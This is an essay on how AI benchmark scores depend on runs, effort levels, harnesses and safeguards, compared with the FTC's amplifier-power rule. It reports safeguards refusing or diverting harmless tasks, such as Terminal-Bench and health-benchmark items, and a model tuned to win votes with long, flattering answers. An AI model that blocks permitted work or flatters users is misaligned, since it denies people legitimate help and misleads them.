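Choosing the best of several settings also favours lucky runs. Suppose a model is equally good at all six of Astra's effort levels, and each run has a chance error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on 500 programming tasks. The best of six runs, one at each level, will then score about 1.9 points too high on average, while a rival model's only run will have no such upward bias.

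For SRE-Bench, OpenAI put the one-attempt score in the table and the four-attempt score in the text. Four attempts raised Astra's score from 88.0% to 99.2%, but raised the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol only from 55.9% to 68.7%. If each of Sol's attempts had the same independent chance of success on every task, four attempts would have raised its score to 96.2%. Most of Sol's failures were therefore on tasks it could rarely solve, while Astra usually solved the tasks it first failed on a later attempt.

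A limit in the test can change a comparison even more. On a set of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, the table lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. That would make the difference about threefold. Neither 39.0% nor 5.5% of 20 is a whole number, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit, but it does not explain which in the footnote.

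### Rivals under different conditions

The ARC-AGI-3 row sets Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web later found the same mismatch in many news reports. The footnote mentions OpenAI's harness only for Astra. A fairer comparison was at least partly available, because OpenAI had already measured 38.3% for Sol on the public games with a harness of its own.

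On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a message, similar to one it receives in Codex, that included the sentence "The goal is clean, mergeable code." The footnote describes no such message for the other models. The message reflects what Codex customers get, and OpenAI did not optimise it for the test, but it may have helped Astra on a benchmark of code quality. Even so, Astra scored 53.3%, below Claude Fable 5's 53.5%.

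The Claude scores also come from mixed conditions. On the design benchmark BenchCAD, they include three changes that Anthropic made to the test, but on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, they use the official settings without Anthropic's changes. OpenAI discloses both choices, and neither is clearly wrong, but a reader would need the footnotes to know that the Claude column combines scores from both approaches.

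When a company reuses another company's score, it can omit the original footnote. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* announced Google's model of that name on 28 October 2026. Google DeepMind's comparison table has a notes column, but it doesn't state the number of attempts or the reasoning effort. The table gives Astra 42.4% on ExploitGym, the same figure OpenAI reported, without mentioning that OpenAI had lifted the time limit. OpenAI says the limit makes little difference to its models, so the omission may not matter much here.

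Where Google used different measurements, the gaps between models changed:

| Benchmark and model | OpenAI's table | Google's table |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, GPT-6 Astra | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 43.3% |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on the science benchmark is 12 points in one table and 20 in the other. Google marks its figures "AA", apparently for Artificial Analysis. Changing the version of a test can also reverse the ranking of two models. Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and Astra 61.2 in OpenAI's table, which uses version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scores 49 and Astra 57 in Google's table, which uses version 5.0.

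Google has described its methods more fully before. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports that Gemini's scores are pass@1 with default sampling unless marked otherwise, that small benchmarks were averaged over several trials, and that most rivals' scores came from the rivals themselves. Disputes about ordinary use are hard to settle without such details. Schoon (2026) reported such a dispute in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, the day after the first Gemini 4 launch.

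### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser ones, and only approved organisations can use it. When a request triggers Fable's safeguards, the system may refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, known as a fallback.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 table for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the higher of the two versions' scores. For ExploitBench, that was Mythos 5's 78.0%. Fable 5, the version available to the public, made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks when its safeguards were set to block them.

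Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. Agentpedia lists 84.3% and 88.0% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, apparently for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reports that the fallback was triggered in 20.9% of Fable's trials. For the next version, Anthropic published the difference itself. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote stating that the safeguards lowered the Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

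The table for Fable 5.2, published on 9 November 2026, also mixes versions. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) notes that the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable column belong to Mythos 5.2. The Claude Opus 5.5 scores beside them were also measured without safeguards, so the comparison is fair, but a Fable subscriber gets neither result.

In the same launch, Anthropic states the effort setting for one programming comparison. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 45.3% at high effort, about the same as Opus 5.5's best score of 45.5%, for roughly half the cost per task. Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% at extra-high effort, so a reader who pairs that score with "half the cost" is combining results from two settings. Another chart in the announcement, on turning a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form, uses a single run per model.

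Testers have at least three ways to handle tasks that reach a fallback model. Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, exclude nine such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Fable 5 scored zero on the business benchmark AutomationBench wherever its safeguards intervened, as Vellum notes. For a health benchmark, OpenAI used the answers that Opus 5 gave when Fable 5.1 refused.

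Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and 10 of them trigger the fallback. The main model solves 60 of the other 90, and the fallback solves 4 of its 10.

| Treatment of the 10 fallback tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 66.7% |
| Count the fallback's answers | 64% |
| Count them as failures | 60% |

The middle figure shows what a customer with the fallback turned on would experience. The first is closer to the main model's own ability, if the missing tasks were not unusually hard or easy. In extreme cases, a score may not describe the named model at all. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%.

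### Do capability and safety scores describe the same system?

OpenAI ran Astra without production safeguards to measure its ability to attack software, as it should in a risk test. But the version that customers received at launch refuses to create working demonstrations of an attack, so Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench does not describe what customers can do with it.

OpenAI also ran its main computer-use safety test without the usual protections, and published a second row of results with AutoReview, a system that checks an agent's actions.

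| Computer-use safety score (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without AutoReview | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| With AutoReview | 4.3% | 1.8% |

The new model appears nine times as safe in the first row and about 2.4 times as safe in the second. A researcher studying how well OpenAI trained the model would want the first comparison, while a customer who keeps AutoReview on would want the second. OpenAI deserves credit for printing both, although it left the second row blank for other companies' models.

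Outside testers may have worked with an earlier version of a model than the one customers get. METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2 appeared on launch day, 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A company that wants results by launch day has to give testers a version before the model is final. The snapshot's name and date let readers see the gap between the version tested and the one released.

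### The closest parallel to dynamic contrast

The June scores for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describe the same underlying model, but no customer could have both Mythos's offensive ability and Fable's protection. Approved Mythos users got a model that scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, while Fable subscribers got a protected version that made no progress on offensive tasks. A dynamic contrast ratio similarly combines two real readings that the screen cannot produce in one image.

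OpenAI's o3 is a weaker parallel to a column of scores from different settings. Its 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 was expensive, and OpenAI never sold the system that achieved it, but the whole score came from one set-up. The column may combine settings that were never used together in one system.

The same thing can happen without any safeguards. Imagine a model with a careful setting and a fast one:

| | Research tasks | Office tasks | Average |
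|---|---|---|---|
| Careful setting | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Fast setting | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Best score for each task type | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Every cell in a launch table with the last row would be accurate, but anyone who left the model on one setting would average 65%. Only a user who switched settings to suit the task, or a product that did so automatically, could realistically expect 75%. The parallel with dynamic contrast is closest when someone averages the rows into a single number. As long as the rows stay separate, a company can correct the impression by labelling them.

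### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with openly available weights, and announced a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rating put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it came from a version that people could not download.

The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". Meta stated in the small print of its announcement that it had optimised this version for conversation. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard a few days later.

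LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so outsiders could read the answers people had voted for. Many of these answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected from developers. It then updated its leaderboard policies to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluation. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

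Meta had disclosed the condition, but few readers would have understood from the small print that it made a difference of 30 places in the ranking. The ranking also compared a version tuned for this leaderboard with rivals' general products.

The number of versions a company tries is another condition. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. If 27 variants are equally good and a company publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors above the true level. Customising a model for voters can raise its score much more.

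Google handled a similar difference more openly later in 2025. One of its models reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google described the Deep Think model it then sold as a "variation" of that model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states prominently in its method that it tested the public model, not the medal winner. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* also discloses that Google's Olympiad result is pass@1 while the others in the comparison are the best of 32, a difference that favoured Google's rivals.

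### Why the US regulates amplifier power

Makers of home audio equipment once had as much freedom in choosing their headline number as AI companies have today. An amplifier's measured power depends on the speaker's impedance (its resistance to the signal), how many channels play at once, the range of pitches, how much distortion the tester accepts and how long the sound lasts.

Suppose an amplifier can deliver 20 volts to each of two speakers, and its power supply can keep up. Power is the square of the voltage divided by the impedance, and the momentary peak of a pure tone is twice its average. The seller could then advertise any of these figures:

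| Description of the same amplifier | Power |
|---|---|
| Average power per channel, 8-ohm speaker | 50 watts |
| Average power per channel, 4-ohm speaker | 100 watts |
| Peak power per channel, 4-ohm speaker | 200 watts |
| Peak power of both channels added together, 4-ohm speakers | 400 watts |

By the early 1970s, buyers could not compare amplifiers because sellers used different measures of power. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responded in 1974 with a binding rule for home entertainment equipment. A seller who advertises power must state the continuous average power per channel, with all associated channels running. The amplifier must sustain that power for at least five minutes at every frequency in its stated range, without exceeding its stated distortion. The seller must display this figure more prominently than any other power claim.

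The original rule let manufacturers choose the impedance, frequency range and distortion limit, as long as they disclosed them. In 2000 the FTC let advertisements leave out some of these details. Two honestly reported figures could therefore come from different tests. In 2024 the FTC fixed the conditions at 8 ohms, 20 to 20,000 hertz and less than 1% distortion, and clarified how to test home-cinema receivers with many channels.

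The FTC took 50 years to move from requiring companies to disclose their test conditions to requiring them all to use the same ones. OpenAI discloses less in its table than the 1974 rule required, since it reports that effort varies but not which effort level produced each score. DisplayHDR is closer to the 2024 rule because all participating manufacturers use the same test, but participation is voluntary.

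The FTC has also had to relax a test condition that was too harsh. The 1974 rule required amplifiers to warm up for an hour at a third of their rated power, which manufacturers argued was far more demanding than playing music at home. In 2000 the FTC lowered the level to an eighth of rated power. The rule does not cover car stereos, whose makers have only a voluntary standard.

### Which AI rules are binding?

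No rule for AI works like the amplifier rule. The closest official document in the United States is *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft of voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, including test settings and statistical uncertainty.

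The European Union's binding requirements apply mainly to documents that regulators see. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and document the methods, criteria, metrics and results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act does not require a company to state the number of attempts or the reasoning effort beside a score in an advertisement.

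The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for reproducible tests, and for elicitation that matches both what realistic attackers could do and the tools the model will have when deployed. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

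California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk. A misleading claim that a model cannot help build a biological weapon could break the law, but a flattering programming score would not. The law does not set a standard number of attempts for testing either ability.

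New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and it now centres on published safety frameworks and on reporting serious incidents within 72 hours.

| Rule | What it asks for on test conditions | Binding? |
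|---|---|---|
| FTC amplifier rule | One fixed test, displayed most prominently | Yes |
| NIST draft guidance | Test settings and uncertainty | No |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation methods and results, for regulators | Yes, for the most powerful models |
| EU code of practice | Reproducible tests and realistic elicitation | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes |
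| New York RAISE Act | Public safety framework | From January 2027 |

General advertising law fills part of the gap. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the tool for academic writing, and that independent tests found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The FTC can therefore already act against companies for advertising scores that hold only under narrow conditions, but it must do so case by case, after the advertisement has appeared, whereas the amplifier rule specifies in advance what every seller must measure.

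### Would fuller reporting cost too much?

Repeated runs can be expensive. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, one run of the company's index used 275 million output tokens, which cost $11,000 at the list price of $40 per million. The 28.3 billion input tokens would add at least $5,660, even if all of them qualified for the cheapest rate. Four more runs would therefore cost more than $66,000, which is a small expense for a company launching such a model but a large one for a university laboratory.

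This is a good reason not to require five runs of everything, but a company can still report its conditions, since it already knows how many runs it made and at which effort level. To find the highest score at any effort level, OpenAI must have results at other levels, which it could publish without extra computing.

A company can also use the same budget to run the model six times at one setting and average the scores. The average has a chance error about 2.4 times smaller than a single run's, and it isn't inflated by picking the best score. However, it doesn't show how effort affects the score. Single runs at several settings may be more useful when two models are far apart on a benchmark, but a company needs repeated runs to support a claimed lead of one point.

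Small testers can at least publish their test methods. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a margin of error with most scores and lists maximum effort, default randomness settings and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes its prompts and marking rules, and specifies the same randomness setting for all reasoning models unless a developer recommends another.

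### If readers remember only one number

One reasonable objection is that footnotes will not help a reader who remembers only the score. The condition on Maverick's rating was in the small print, and most of OpenAI's conditions are below 40 rows of figures. More footnotes could make a launch page harder to read without changing what people remember.

The amplifier rule accounts for this by letting a seller publish other power figures but specifying which one must be most prominent. An AI company could likewise announce an everyday score and put the peak score beneath it, so that people remember the score most of them will get.

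Adding a short label to the model's name can also help. Artificial Analysis lists a score of 65 for "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", at a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44.1 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra, also at maximum effort, scored 57 at $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task. Some reports will leave out the label, but a journalist who copies the full name will include the two main conditions.

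Cost can change which result seems most impressive. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. A headline about the highest score would leave out Sol's result, which may be more useful to someone with thousands of routine tasks.

### Can companies optimise for any fixed condition?

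Once companies know the official test, they will design for it. Meta tuned a model to win votes on LMArena, and screens passed VESA's old brightness test by turning off most of the backlight. A standard effort level or harness for AI would encourage the same behaviour.

Designing a product to do well on a test does less harm when the test closely resembles real use. An amplifier designed for the 2024 rule will deliver its rated power to an ordinary 8-ohm speaker with little distortion, which is what most buyers want. A chatbot designed to win votes may just give longer and more flattering answers. The people who set the test conditions therefore have to be able to change them, as VESA and the FTC did.

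Keeping test questions secret prevents a company from optimising its models for them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of a Gemini Flash Lite model with partners that include the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons. Cryptographic protection prevents Google from using the outside tests to improve later models. Even when the questions are secret, however, a company can train on similar tasks or choose the effort level that gives the best score.

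If the conditions are left open, a company can still optimise its table without improving the model, by picking the effort, harness and safeguards separately for each row. Under a fixed condition, it has to change the model or the product to raise its scores, and some of those changes will benefit users.
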